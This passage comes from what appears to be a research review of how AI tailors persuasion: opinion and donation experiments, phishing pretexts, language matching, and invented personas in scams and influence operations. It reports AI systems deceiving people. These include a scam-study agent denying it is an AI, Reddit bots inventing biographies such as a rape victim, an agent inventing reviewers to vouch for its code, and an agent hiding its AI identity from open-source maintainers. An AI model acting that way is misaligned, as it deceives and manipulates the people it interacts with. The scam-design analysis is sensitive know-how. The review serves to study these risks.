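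Online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, fundraisers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and the models by about 13, all compared with a chat about something non-political. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The models still moved opinions by 4.1 points more than the coached debaters did.

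That lead disappeared when the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their messages. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word message, while the models replied in under a second with an average of 294 words. With a delay of about 92 seconds and messages of about 55 words, the models did as well as the coached debaters, give or take 1.7 points. The models' factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the analysis found no clear difference between humans and models.

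The researchers did not test whether tailoring played a part, because no condition varied how much a model knew about the person. They told the models to persuade by providing information. Both the models and the humans could adapt to what the other person wrote, so both probably did some tailoring. Tailoring doesn't seem to explain the gap between models and humans, since the number of claims accounts for nearly all of it. Human persuaders who said they relied more on stories, listening or their partner's values than on facts did no better than those who relied on facts.

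The speed and length limit doesn't rule out tailoring, however, because a short message also has less room for it. People who talked with the limited models rated the models' arguments about 12 points weaker and felt about 7 points less understood. The limit reduced both information and responsiveness, though information fell more.

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence. The prompt told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. This experiment also didn't compare tailored with untailored conversations. The researchers didn't repeat the speed limit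 either, so Claude's lead in raising money may have a different cause from the models' lead in changing opinions.

### Does AI persuade well because it tailors?

Models persuade well and can easily tailor their arguments, but tailoring may not be why they persuade well. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, infers from the debate experiment that personalisation was "crucial", because GPT-4 with personal details did significantly better than humans and GPT-4 without them did not.

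But a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. The two intervals, +26% to +161% and −16% to +77%, overlap substantially, and the direct comparison between the two versions of GPT-4 is inconclusive after the correction.

A poor baseline can make personalisation look more persuasive than it is. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) describes an earlier preprint by White and colleagues in which personalised conversations with a chatbot led to larger donations than non-personalised conversations on an unrelated topic. The difference in donations includes the effect of asking for money at all, as well as any effect of the tailoring.

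Most evidence that models are persuasive comes from studies that did not tailor their messages. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that explicitly used personalisation. Personal details supplied in advance therefore can't be the main reason for models' success in this research. Tailoring that a model does on its own during a conversation is harder to rule out, because no experiment described here prevented it.

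### Labels, and what people volunteer

A model without a profile of someone can still tailor its arguments to what they say in a conversation. If a man writes that he opposes a new rail line because of the noise, the model can answer the point about noise. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that this is common. It rated four models on how far they used tailored messages, and under a plain prompt each model scored higher for tailoring than for building rapport. A prompt to use information hardly changed the tailoring scores, which went from 4.15 to 4.12 for GPT and from 3.92 to 3.87 for Grok. Experiments that add a profile to a conversation therefore measure what the profile contributes beyond what the model learns from the conversation itself.

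Demographic labels probably contribute little because they are a poor guide to a person's reasons. Two 60-year-old conservative women may oppose the same tax for different reasons. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites the argument that tailoring should use richer characteristics, such as personality or moral values. Research on political advertising provides some support for this. Across three studies, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) found that adverts matched to personality kept a persuasive advantage even when a popup warned people about the targeting.

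Poor information can't be the whole explanation, though. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each person's own explanation of their view, which is about as relevant as personal information can be, and the gain was still below one point. The models may have been able to get much the same information by talking to the person.

If so, personal details should matter more in a single message, where the model can't learn about the recipient as it goes. The evidence for this is weak. Hackenburg and Margetts found no clear benefit from personalising single messages, but they used demographic details. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A better test would base each message on the recipient's own reasons and compare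 it with one written for someone else who holds the same opinion.

In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, but they also took longer and had more room for facts, so the difference alone is weak evidence that tailoring makes arguments more persuasive.

Making many claims may substitute for knowing the listener. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in their 2026 paper that a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to make one the person finds convincing. A model that makes 37 claims in a conversation has less need to know beforehand which will work. That would help explain why tailoring added so little to long conversations and may have added more to debates in which GPT-4 wrote a sentence or two at a time, although nobody has tested this directly.

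### Opinions, ratings and actions

Most of these experiments measured opinions rather than actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models talked with 14,779 adults in the UK and asked them to sign real petitions with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the model to provide information about the issue worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting signatures.

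Across 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, a version's effect on opinions had almost no correlation with its effect on signing (0.05). With so few versions, the true correlation could be as large as about 0.5 in either direction. The researchers still warn that comparisons between personalised and generic messages may mislead if they measure only opinions. The small effect of tailoring on political views may not apply to requests for action.

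Caffier and colleagues tested whether tailoring affects people's actions, though with very small sums. Participants read six short posts from cancer charities and could divide a 10-cent bonus among the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 or human writers had written each post for people in general, for the reader's demographic group, or for a very different group. The 24 groups were based on age, gender, politics and religiosity, so this was closer to group targeting than to tailoring for one person.

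In the first experiment, with 658 people, posts tailored to the reader's group raised no more money than general posts, and posts tailored to the wrong group raised less. In the second, with 642 people, posts tailored to the reader's group received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for general posts. The difference of 2.6 percentage points is about a quarter of a cent per post. This figure combines human and AI writers, and the experiment could not show that tailoring helped one more than the other.

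People's ratings of the AI posts suggest that guessing a reader's group wrong reduces persuasiveness more than guessing it right increases it. In the second experiment, people rated GPT-4.5's general posts 4.94 on a 7-point scale of persuasiveness, its posts tailored to the reader's group 4.93, and its posts tailored to the wrong group 4.55. A sender who has to guess who the reader is might therefore do better with a general message.

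*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes recent studies in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected people's trust and empathy during conversations about charity, but had no consistent effect on their donations.

### Arguments and pretexts

Phishing emails seem to gain more from tailoring than political arguments do. AI tailoring raised clicks by about 50% in the like-for-like Braunschweig comparison, while personal information made political conversations about 5% more persuasive. The two figures are only roughly comparable, but there are good reasons to expect a difference.

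A personal detail is rarely a reason to believe a political claim. If someone wants to convince Marta Zielińska, the bookkeeper in Poznań, that sales tax should rise, mentioning her talk on the subject may flatter her, but it doesn't make the case stronger. In a phishing email, the same detail helps explain why a stranger is writing to her. The email can succeed without changing her mind about anything, as long as she finds it normal that someone who heard her talk would send her a document.

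A pretext also works best when the recipient hardly thinks about it. The political conversations lasted between 9 and 14 minutes, and the models used that time to present many facts. An email that gave as many reasons to open a document would look odd. The writer of a phishing email has room for only a point or two, as GPT-4 did in the timed debates, so it matters more whether those points suit the recipient.

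The petition experiments suggest something similar. Effects on opinions were largest among people who had not supported the cause, while effects on signing were largest among people who already supported it. Marta probably doesn't object to commenting on a colleague's document, so the email only has to give her a reason to do it now. If she writes back to ask why the sender needs her in particular, the exchange becomes more like an argument, and quick, detailed answers may matter more than further facts about her.

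## Writing in the recipient's language and to their culture

A model can write in a reader's native language at almost no extra cost. Experiments suggest that matching a reader's language or culture can help, make no difference or backfire, depending partly on what the reader expects from the sender. The evidence is more limited than for tailoring a message's content, and little of it concerns fraud.

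### Translation, fluency, dialect and cultural knowledge

Translating carries the meaning of a text into another language. Writing like a native means producing what a native speaker would have written from scratch, including stock phrases. Matching register or dialect means using the recipient's variety of the language, such as office Polish or African American English. Cultural knowledge includes titles, holidays, which institution sends which letter, and how directly a stranger may ask for something.

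The boundaries between these are not sharp. A Polish email can have native grammar and still open with a word-for-word translation of "I hope this email finds you well", when a Polish writer would probably have started differently. Norwegian has two official written standards, so writing native Norwegian also means choosing a variety. Japanese honorific verb forms, like Polish forms of address, tie grammar to culture, because the writer has to know the sender's rank relative to the recipient.

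*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) measured how much cultural guidance improves a model's translations of emails between English and Japanese. Participants rated the emails' appropriateness at 5.52 on average when the prompt said only to translate, 5.72 when it also described the audience, and 5.83 when it gave cultural instructions. Describing the audience achieved about two-thirds of the gain, and the further gain from cultural instructions was not statistically significant. These gains are small, and a more appropriate email is not necessarily more persuasive.

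### Why a shared language might raise trust

Fluent writing avoids the mistakes that people use as a warning sign, though this only matters to readers who know the language well enough to notice them. A message in a familiar language is also easier to read, which matters most to someone who would struggle to read it in another language.

A shared language can also suggest that the sender belongs to the same community. This used to be a reasonable inference for a language with only a million speakers, because few outsiders could write it. Language models have made the inference unreliable, but people may still make it.

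A message in their first language can make people who live abroad wary. *Linguistic Protection from Phishing* surveyed 400 US residents fluent in English, 100 native speakers each of Mandarin, Korean, Spanish and English. In a test with simulated emails, people who learned English as a second language were at lower risk of phishing than native English speakers. One theme in their experiences of phishing was "the weariness of receiving emails in their native language". Someone who deals with their American bank in English has good reason to be suspicious if it suddenly writes in Korean.

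### Accommodation theory and style matching

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people adjust their speech to each other. In communication accommodation theory, convergence means shifting towards a partner's accent, speed, vocabulary or language, and divergence means shifting away from them. In *Communication, context, and consequence*, Giles, Coupland and Coupland explain convergence mainly as a way to gain approval or fit in. They cite many studies in which people rated convergent speakers as warmer, more cooperative or more competent.

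There is less evidence that convergence makes people comply. Giles and his co-authors describe a 1988 experiment by Buller and Aune in which a man asked people to volunteer their help. People were more likely to agree if he spoke at their speed. A follow-up, *The effects of speech rate similarity on compliance*, found no direct link between similar speed and compliance. Similar speed did make the speaker seem closer and more involved, and people who saw him that way were more likely to comply. Speaking speed also has no obvious equivalent in an email.

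Linguistic style matching applies the same idea to function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions. Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002) found that people matched each other's style in two online chat experiments, with 130 and 32 participants, and in transcripts of Richard Nixon's Watergate conversations. The amount of matching was unrelated to how participants or judges rated the quality of the interaction. Other research has linked matching to liking, but *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking* points out that people who match may have been similar before they met.

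*LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) found that models adjust their grammar to match their partner's without being told to. An experiment that tells a model to match someone's style may therefore be comparing strong matching with weaker matching. People also adjust to models, about as much as they do to other people, according to *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026).

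Matching someone's language doesn't always signal closeness. In 1970s Montreal, some French Canadian shoppers used fluent English to ask English-speaking shop assistants for a French-speaking one. In the theory's terms, the shoppers converged in language but expressed distance by asking for someone else.

Listeners can also misread convergence. Giles and colleagues describe Black West Indian immigrants in a British city who believed they were adopting their white neighbours' speech, and who did sound indistinguishable from them. White listeners heard them moving towards a working-class dialect that the listeners themselves were trying to lose. In another study, some nurses used baby talk with elderly residents regardless of the residents' abilities, and the more independent residents found it demeaning. A sender who guesses how someone talks from their surname, age or photograph could easily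 cause similar offence.

### When an AI uses the recipient's dialect

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) tested dialect matching with 498 speakers of African American English. Participants watched short videos and answered difficult questions about them, with suggestions from two simulated AI agents. One agent wrote in standard American English and the other in African American English. GPT-4 had translated phrases into African American English in advance, and the researchers kept only those that at least four of five reviewers recognised as the dialect.

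The statistical analysis covered the 399 participants who noticed the dialect. They accepted slightly more suggestions from the standard-English agent (a difference of 0.12 standard deviations) and trusted it more (0.19). Some found the dialect agent fun or relatable, but others thought it sounded like a joke or a stereotype of Black culture. In a parallel test, 487 speakers of Queer slang found that the slang agent felt more like a social presence but was also more frustrating, and there was no significant difference in trust or reliance.

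These results may not apply to a persona. Participants knew they were dealing with a language model, and some objected to an AI using their dialect at all. One especially disliked the idea if the programmer wasn't Black. People who believed a member of their own community was writing to them might react more warmly. But dialect that seemed exaggerated could offend them for the same reasons, and it might also expose the persona.

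### A familiar face in India

The most favourable result for cultural matching comes from a field experiment with low-literacy women in India. Rani, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos*, showed 350 women a 12-minute AI-generated video in Hindi that corrected ten false beliefs about health. Another 84 women saw no video. The script was always the same, but the presenter looked like either a woman from the viewers' community or a Western woman. The women rated their beliefs before and after on a scale from −1 (full agreement with the misinformation) to +1 (full rejection).

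Scores rose by 0.121 with the local-looking presenter and by 0.064 with the Western-looking one. After adjustment for the women's starting scores, the local-looking presenter's advantage was 0.099 (95% confidence interval 0.031 to 0.168). The two groups had different average scores before the video, which makes this result less certain. The unadjusted difference between the two gains is 0.057 (interval roughly −0.02 to 0.14). The advantage also disappeared after two weeks and returned after three, which is hard to explain.

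At three weeks, the advantage was much larger for beliefs that families and communities enforce, such as blaming women for infertility (0.192), than for gaps in medical knowledge (0.041). Rani and colleagues argue that a woman who gives up an enforced belief can lose her standing, so it helps if the correction comes from someone who seems to belong to her community. A fraudster might benefit from the same effect when asking for something that depends on belonging, such as a favour between colleagues.

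However, the experiment had no truly neutral presenter. The women may have found it odd to hear a Western-looking woman speak Hindi, which could have reduced her influence. Caffier and colleagues' cancer-charity experiments suggested something similar, since posts aimed at the wrong group did worse than general ones. The Indian study also changed only the presenter's appearance, so it tested the effect of seeming to belong to a community, not the effect of language.

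### Does language add anything to a tailored message?

None of these experiments tested the same tailored message in two languages on people who could read both, so they can't show whether language adds anything once the content is tailored. Studies that involve several languages usually change the recipients along with the language.

In *Mind the Gap!*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) gave 720 people in the United States £1.50 each to divide between themselves and the wildlife charity WWF. Participants read adverts in their native language, English or Spanish, written by humans, an AI model or both together. Average donations did not differ significantly between the versions. Spanish-speaking women who believed an AI had written their advert gave 22% less than those who thought a human had, £0.73 compared with £0.94. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and this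 was one subgroup among several, so the result needs repeating.

Phishing studies have the same limitation. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) had native speakers translate a phishing study for 300 German and 300 Japanese participants. The Germans were less susceptible than the Japanese or an American group, but the groups differed in nationality as well as language, and the Japanese participants were older.

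In *Linguistic Hooks*, Menon, Vinayaga-Sureshkanth and colleagues (2025) sent test emails in English to three groups in the United States. Recently resettled African refugees, most of whom read little English, clicked on 4 of 228 emails (1.8%). African immigrant students clicked on 36 of 568 (6.3%) and US-born students on 68 of 736 (9.2%). Poor English may not explain the refugees' low rate, since there were only 19 of them, they were new to email, and some had lost access to their accounts. Menon and colleagues warn that an attack in the refugees' own language could be more dangerous.

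Another difficulty is that language models may behave differently in different languages. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), models negotiating with each other reached agreement in about 93% of games in English, and significantly less often in Gujarati and Punjabi. If a researcher asks a model to write the same appeal in English and Polish, the two versions may therefore contain different arguments. It would be safer to settle the content first, then translate it and have bilingual readers check the translation.

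A convincing study would also have to be large. If 10% of recipients clicked on a tailored email in English and 13% clicked on it in Polish, researchers would need about 1,800 bilingual recipients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Without such a study, the best guess is that the answer depends on who the sender claims to be. Marta Zielińska, the bookkeeper in Poznań, would find it strange if a bookkeeper from the same region wrote to her in English, so that identity is unlikely to persuade her unless the message is in Polish. She would expect a foreign software company to write in English, so Polish might add little or even look odd. Writing in the recipient's language probably helps most when the recipient reads the alternative poorly or when the sender claims to be local.

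### Uneven quality across languages

Tailoring by language can also fail because the model is weak in that language. Biswas and colleagues cite a test in which Llama-2-7b, a small open model from 2023, gave valid definitions for 42 of 100 Spanish words and used only 3 of 100 correctly in context. On a multilingual knowledge test, GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English and 84% in Spanish. Both models are far out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but they suggest that the choice of model can matter as much as the choice of language.

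Models that filter phishing have also had uneven results across languages. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 classified 97.2% of emails correctly in English but only 70.9% in Bangla. Its false alarms rose from 2.4% to 30.6% of legitimate emails (the published percentages imply 4 and 52 out of 170), while it missed no more phishing in Bangla than in English. People who rely on such a filter might start to ignore its warnings.

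Cultural errors are harder to detect automatically than grammatical ones. Rani and colleagues note that AI image and video generators tend to show South Asian people as an outsider would see them. Two local healthcare providers reviewed every script for the Indian videos to check that the women would understand it and that it used everyday local words instead of clinical terms. A fraudster who can't read the language can't easily make these checks. Even a correct style can be wrong for the situation. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) cites research in which a style that didn't suit a chatbot's role reduced satisfaction and trust.

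### Were small languages a protection?

Officials in several small countries say that their languages used to protect people from foreign fraudsters. This is probably partly true, but the protection had weakened before language models became common, and AI is only one of the reasons.

Iceland is the clearest early case. Online fraud there surged in about 2018 and 2019, after Google's and Microsoft's translation apps had become good at Icelandic. The Press Herald reported that one large bank saw about six times as many cases as the year before, and that police put losses to foreign fraudsters at $13 million in twelve months. Criminals posed as company managers and asked for urgent payments. A police detective said their messages still contained typical translation errors but read "remarkably well". But the government had lifted its limits on sending money abroad only months before the apps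 became good enough. Either change could have attracted fraudsters, and the figures aren't enough to tell their effects apart.

People in Estonia lost €29 million to fraud in 2025, according to *A surge in scams costs Estonian people 29 million euros* by RIA, the country's Information System Authority. RIA says this was three times more than the year before, but the increase may have been closer to fourfold, since its *Fraudsters made off with millions* gives losses of €7 million for the first 11 months of 2024. RIA links the rise to the collapse of the language barrier. Poor grammar and the use of Russian had been useful warning signs, but many fraudsters now used fluent Estonian.

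Much of that fluency came from Estonian speakers recruited by foreign call centres. A single scam often used two or three of them in different roles, such as a bank official and a police officer. RIA's *Cyberspace in 2025*, last updated in February 2026, says real people had carried out the phone scams so far, while criminals used AI for phishing emails, messages and websites. The machinery maker Hekotek alone lost more than €1 million in a fraud that began with a phone call. RIA's figures do not show how much of the total was due to AI.

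Elsewhere in the Baltics, language seems to have protected people from scam calls as well as badly written emails. Lithuania had the region's lowest losses from phone fraud, and The Baltic Times' *Fraud in the Baltics* attributes this to language skills. The callers mainly used Russian, which many people in Estonia and Latvia speak.

The increase was much smaller in Finland than in Estonia. Finnish losses to digital fraud rose by about 15%, from €62.9 million in 2024 to €72.5 million in 2025, according to Finance Finland, an industry body that partly blames AI for phishing messages that are convincing and written in fluent Finnish. If fluent AI writing were the main cause in both countries, the increases might be more similar. But Finnish banks stopped or reversed €75.5 million of the €148 million that fraudsters tried to steal in 2025, so losses there depend on both how many people the messages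 deceive and how well banks catch fraudulent payments.

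## Invented identities and false witnesses

Senders tailor by identity when they choose who to be based on whom they are addressing. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) quotes a trafficking survivor whom a criminal group in Myanmar had forced to defraud strangers online. The survivor had to pose as a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The identity had to appeal to targets without prompting them to check it, so the group chose an industry that made her seem financially independent and that most men wouldn't ask much about.

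Most of the identities described below suit a group of people rather than one person, and a few suit nobody in particular.

### What a false identity exploits

Impersonating a real person exploits authority or trust that the person has already earned. If Marta Zielińska, the bookkeeper in Poznań, gets an email that appears to come from the head of her trade association, the name gives her a reason to take it seriously before she reads it. Organisations can also borrow authority this way. Fortune (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a think tank that advertised notable contributors and carried misattributed research. OpenAI considers the institute the core of a pro-Russian influence operation.

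An invented person has no reputation to borrow, but the operator can choose every trait, and often makes the persona seem to share the reader's situation. In 2024, fake accounts run by Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens while posting about the war in Gaza, according to Michigan Public (2024). The accounts that OpenAI linked to Iran in *STORM-2035* (2025) posed as residents of whichever country they were writing about.

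These identities suited whole audiences. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage a single influencer who was criticising the United States. OpenAI thought the tactic was new. The personas only had to look like an audience that wanted more of this criticism, without persuading the influencer of anything.

A sender can exploit the intimacy of a long relationship. Most of the messages contain no request, so the recipient has little to be suspicious of and keeps supplying details that the sender can use later. When the sender does ask for something, the recipient would have to doubt a friend to refuse.

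A false witness is a second persona, run by the same agent or operator, that vouches for the first. Someone who doubts a stranger may look for a person with no stake in the matter and find the false witness, which appears to be independent. The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says* reports that by 2024 several groups were using OpenAI's models to write fake replies to their own posts. The agent in AISI's July 2026 test similarly invented reviewers to support its code.

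One person could always run several personas, but had to remember what each had said and make each sound different from the others. A language model can do both easily. This probably matters most for long relationships and false witnesses.

### A week with an invented friend

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends or courts someone by text for weeks, then steers them towards a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people from inside such operations, most of them low-level workers. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets or built their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish, translate or draft messages. None described fully automated trust-building, and insiders said forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

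To test whether a model could do this work, the researchers enrolled 32 volunteers from a university community and its networks in what they called a study of online relationships. Each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an agent.

Women chatted with Jairam, a 31-year-old freelance software engineer from Mumbai, and men with Ananya, a 33-year-old social media consultant from Delhi. Gender was the only part of the persona that depended on the volunteer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the messages, and the surrounding software made them look more like a person's. The software kept track of earlier conversations, added pauses and small mistakes, stopped sending messages at night and sometimes restarted a conversation that had lapsed.

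The researchers told the agent to deny being an AI. In a separate test, they gave the same instructions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked each one, in five different ways, whether it was an AI. None admitted it in 300 attempts.

The backstory helped the agent explain away its lapses. One volunteer grew suspicious because Jairam's answers were so caring, and asked whether he was using AI to write them. Jairam said he was typing between work projects, and the volunteer believed him. When the agent forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted this.

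The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who received similar personas and instructions. Both partners followed a week-long plan based on real scam playbooks, without the romance. The agent's plan began with small talk and included a "sick day" to gain sympathy. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app in place of the fake investment.

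Of the 32 volunteers, 22 finished the week. They reported more emotional trust in the agent than in the human partner (p = 0.004) and a stronger sense of connection (p = 0.020). The agent also scored higher on an average of several trust scales (p = 0.007). It scored higher on perceived reliability and online trust too, but those differences could be due to chance. The agent persuaded 46% of volunteers to install its app and the human partners 18%, or about ten people compared with four.

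The trust result is stronger than the compliance result. Every volunteer received both requests, so the compliance comparison depends on the people who agreed to only one. If all four who installed the human partner's app also installed the agent's, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If one of the four refused the agent, the figure rises to 7%.

The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, and the agent recommended a productivity app that its persona had mentioned two days earlier as a friend's project. Some volunteers may have preferred a productivity app, or agreed more readily because they had already heard of it. The human partners and the agent had all introduced themselves as part of the study team, so agreeing may partly reflect trust in the university.

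The human partners may also have been a weak comparison. Volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent, which suggests it was much more engaging or more available. The staff chatted as part of their normal jobs. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real fraudsters have months of practice and strong reasons to succeed. On the other hand, the researchers expected university volunteers to be harder to fool than typical victims, because the volunteers were probably more used to digital technology.

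The study's main limitation for identity tailoring is that the AI and human partners both had invented identities. The study compares them at the same deception, so it can't show how much the deception added. Measuring that would take another arm in which the same agent was just as attentive but either disclosed that it was an AI or had a persona designed for someone else.

### Invented biographies on Reddit

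r/ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost four million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had AI-run accounts comment on 1,061 posts without telling anyone that an AI had written the comments. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025.

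The researchers' draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three arms. In the personalised arm, a separate model first inferred five attributes of the poster from their last 100 posts and comments.

| Arm | What the model had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | The post and the poster's inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
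| Community-aligned | The post, after training on comments that had earned deltas | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human baseline | | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The estimated effect of tailoring is the difference between the first two rows, 1.2 percentage points. If the arms were about equal in size, the confidence interval runs from roughly −7 to +10 points, so the experiment was far too small to detect an effect this small. The estimate is consistent with the large conversation experiments, in which personal information added little. Training on the forum's successful comments didn't help either, but that arm used one specially trained model while the others drew on three, so the training may not be the reason.

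None of this measures the effect of the invented biographies. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists comments in which the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. In some of these comments the AI claimed authority, and in others it claimed experience that makes disagreement feel insensitive. The experiment had no arm in which the AI could argue but not invent a biography, and the draft does not report how many comments included one. It is also unclear whether the models chose biographies to suit particular posters, as identity tailoring would require.

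The comparison with humans is easier to interpret, but still uncertain. Many human comments on a forum are hasty, while the researchers' system wrote 16 replies to each post and published the one that another model ranked highest. The draft includes a stricter comparison with individual users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The personalised arm did better than 98% of them, so careless human comments probably don't explain the whole gap. Some of the remaining advantage may come from the biographies, because an honest expert can't produce a relevant personal experience for every topic.

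The researchers also excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478 of the 1,061. If people who hadn't changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the exclusion would inflate the AI's success rate. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which is about half the average rate across the three arms, but its totals may include follow-up replies and deleted posts.

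The experiment is therefore good evidence that undisclosed AI comments, some with invented biographies, earned deltas from real people at well above the average rate for human comments. The exact multiple is much less certain, and other researchers can't check it because the full results will never be published.

### The ethical dispute

The moderators objected that nobody had consented and that they would have refused permission. They also said the ethics commission had approved "values based arguments", and the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The information scientist Casey Fiesler, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that the forum can't do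 its job if members suspect they are talking to bots.

The researchers replied that people on the forum had asked for counterarguments, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that one of them had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but thought the subject was important enough to justify doing so. The university at first defended publication and told the moderators that the risks were minimal, although it had given the lead researcher a formal warning.

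According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand, in 2024, to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and stopped using the data.

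The disagreement is partly about whether a field experiment was necessary. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving anyone. A copy can't show whether a poster would really award a delta, so the researchers had a case for testing in public. But that case doesn't justify the invented biographies, which were the most harmful part of the deception. The researchers learned almost nothing from them because no arm of the experiment varied them.

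### Personas under human direction

In most documented cases outside research, people choose the identities and use a model to make them convincing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes operators who used its models to apply for remote jobs under invented personas. They combined detailed prompts with automated loops to produce "tailored, credible résumés at scale". Because the personas were invented, the operators could tailor the applicant's identity to each vacancy as well as the résumé. Other people, who may have been contractors, used ChatGPT to complete application tasks and to write what looked like messages to the main operators about payments and personas.

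The best-documented recent case is an Iranian operation that OpenAI exposed on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators offered articles about the US-Iran conflict to online publications under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets since July 2025. The operators, who mostly wrote their prompts in Persian, used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write pitches to editors.

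According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), most of the invented journalists' biographies placed them in the United States, and the operators gave them matching social media accounts. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that one of them, "Ervin B. Hoskins", appeared in a small Florida newspaper, on Daily Kos and in Middle East Monitor. An American freelancer who criticises the war seems to have no reason to favour Iran, so the same column is more persuasive under his name than under an Iranian official's.

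The operation seems to have gained more from getting articles past editors than from inventing commenters. Its social media comments drew few likes or replies, while one outlet that ran its articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports the same pattern across the Iranian operation and a Russian one that OpenAI exposed at the same time. Those followers may not have read the articles, however, and nobody has measured whether the articles changed any opinions.

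The Russian operators also hired real people. Using a fabricated identity, they ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, where local staff apparently did honest research without knowing whom they worked for. Such employees would be more convincing than false witnesses because they believe what they say and anyone can meet them. OpenAI concluded that both operations closely resembled those from before AI, and that AI made some of the work easier.

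### Agents that act largely alone

The account "Kai Gritun" appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 1 February 2026, and within two weeks it had proposed 103 code changes to 95 projects. Maintainers accepted several of them, including some in widely used projects, without knowing that an AI agent had written them. Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* that the agent then emailed maintainers to offer paid consulting and cited the accepted changes as credentials. Neither its GitHub profile nor its website disclosed that it was an AI. The agent disclosed this only when it contacted Nolan Lawson, an engineer at Socket, the security company that investigated the account.

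The agent used the same false identity with everyone, so it wasn't tailoring its identity to particular people. Its credentials were real. The maintainers had judged its code independently, and the code was good. But they had vouched only for those changes, and had no reason to consider who the contributor was or what it might do once trusted. Apostol compares the pattern to the attack on xz-utils, a widely used compression tool, in which a contributor spent years earning trust before adding a hidden way into other people's systems. There is no evidence that Kai Gritun planned anything similar.

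Apostol writes that the agent did all this without human intervention. But somebody must have set it up, and may have told it to look for paid work or to avoid mentioning that it was an AI. Because its instructions are unknown, the case is weak evidence about what agents do unprompted.

The author scam that the neuroscientist Russ Poldrack described in *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam* (October 2026) is even harder to classify. Someone claiming to be David Epstein, a bestselling nonfiction author, emailed Poldrack to praise one of his books. Poldrack answered in earnest, in case the email was real. Each reply brought more praise and another question. After two days he still didn't know what the sender wanted, so he asked.

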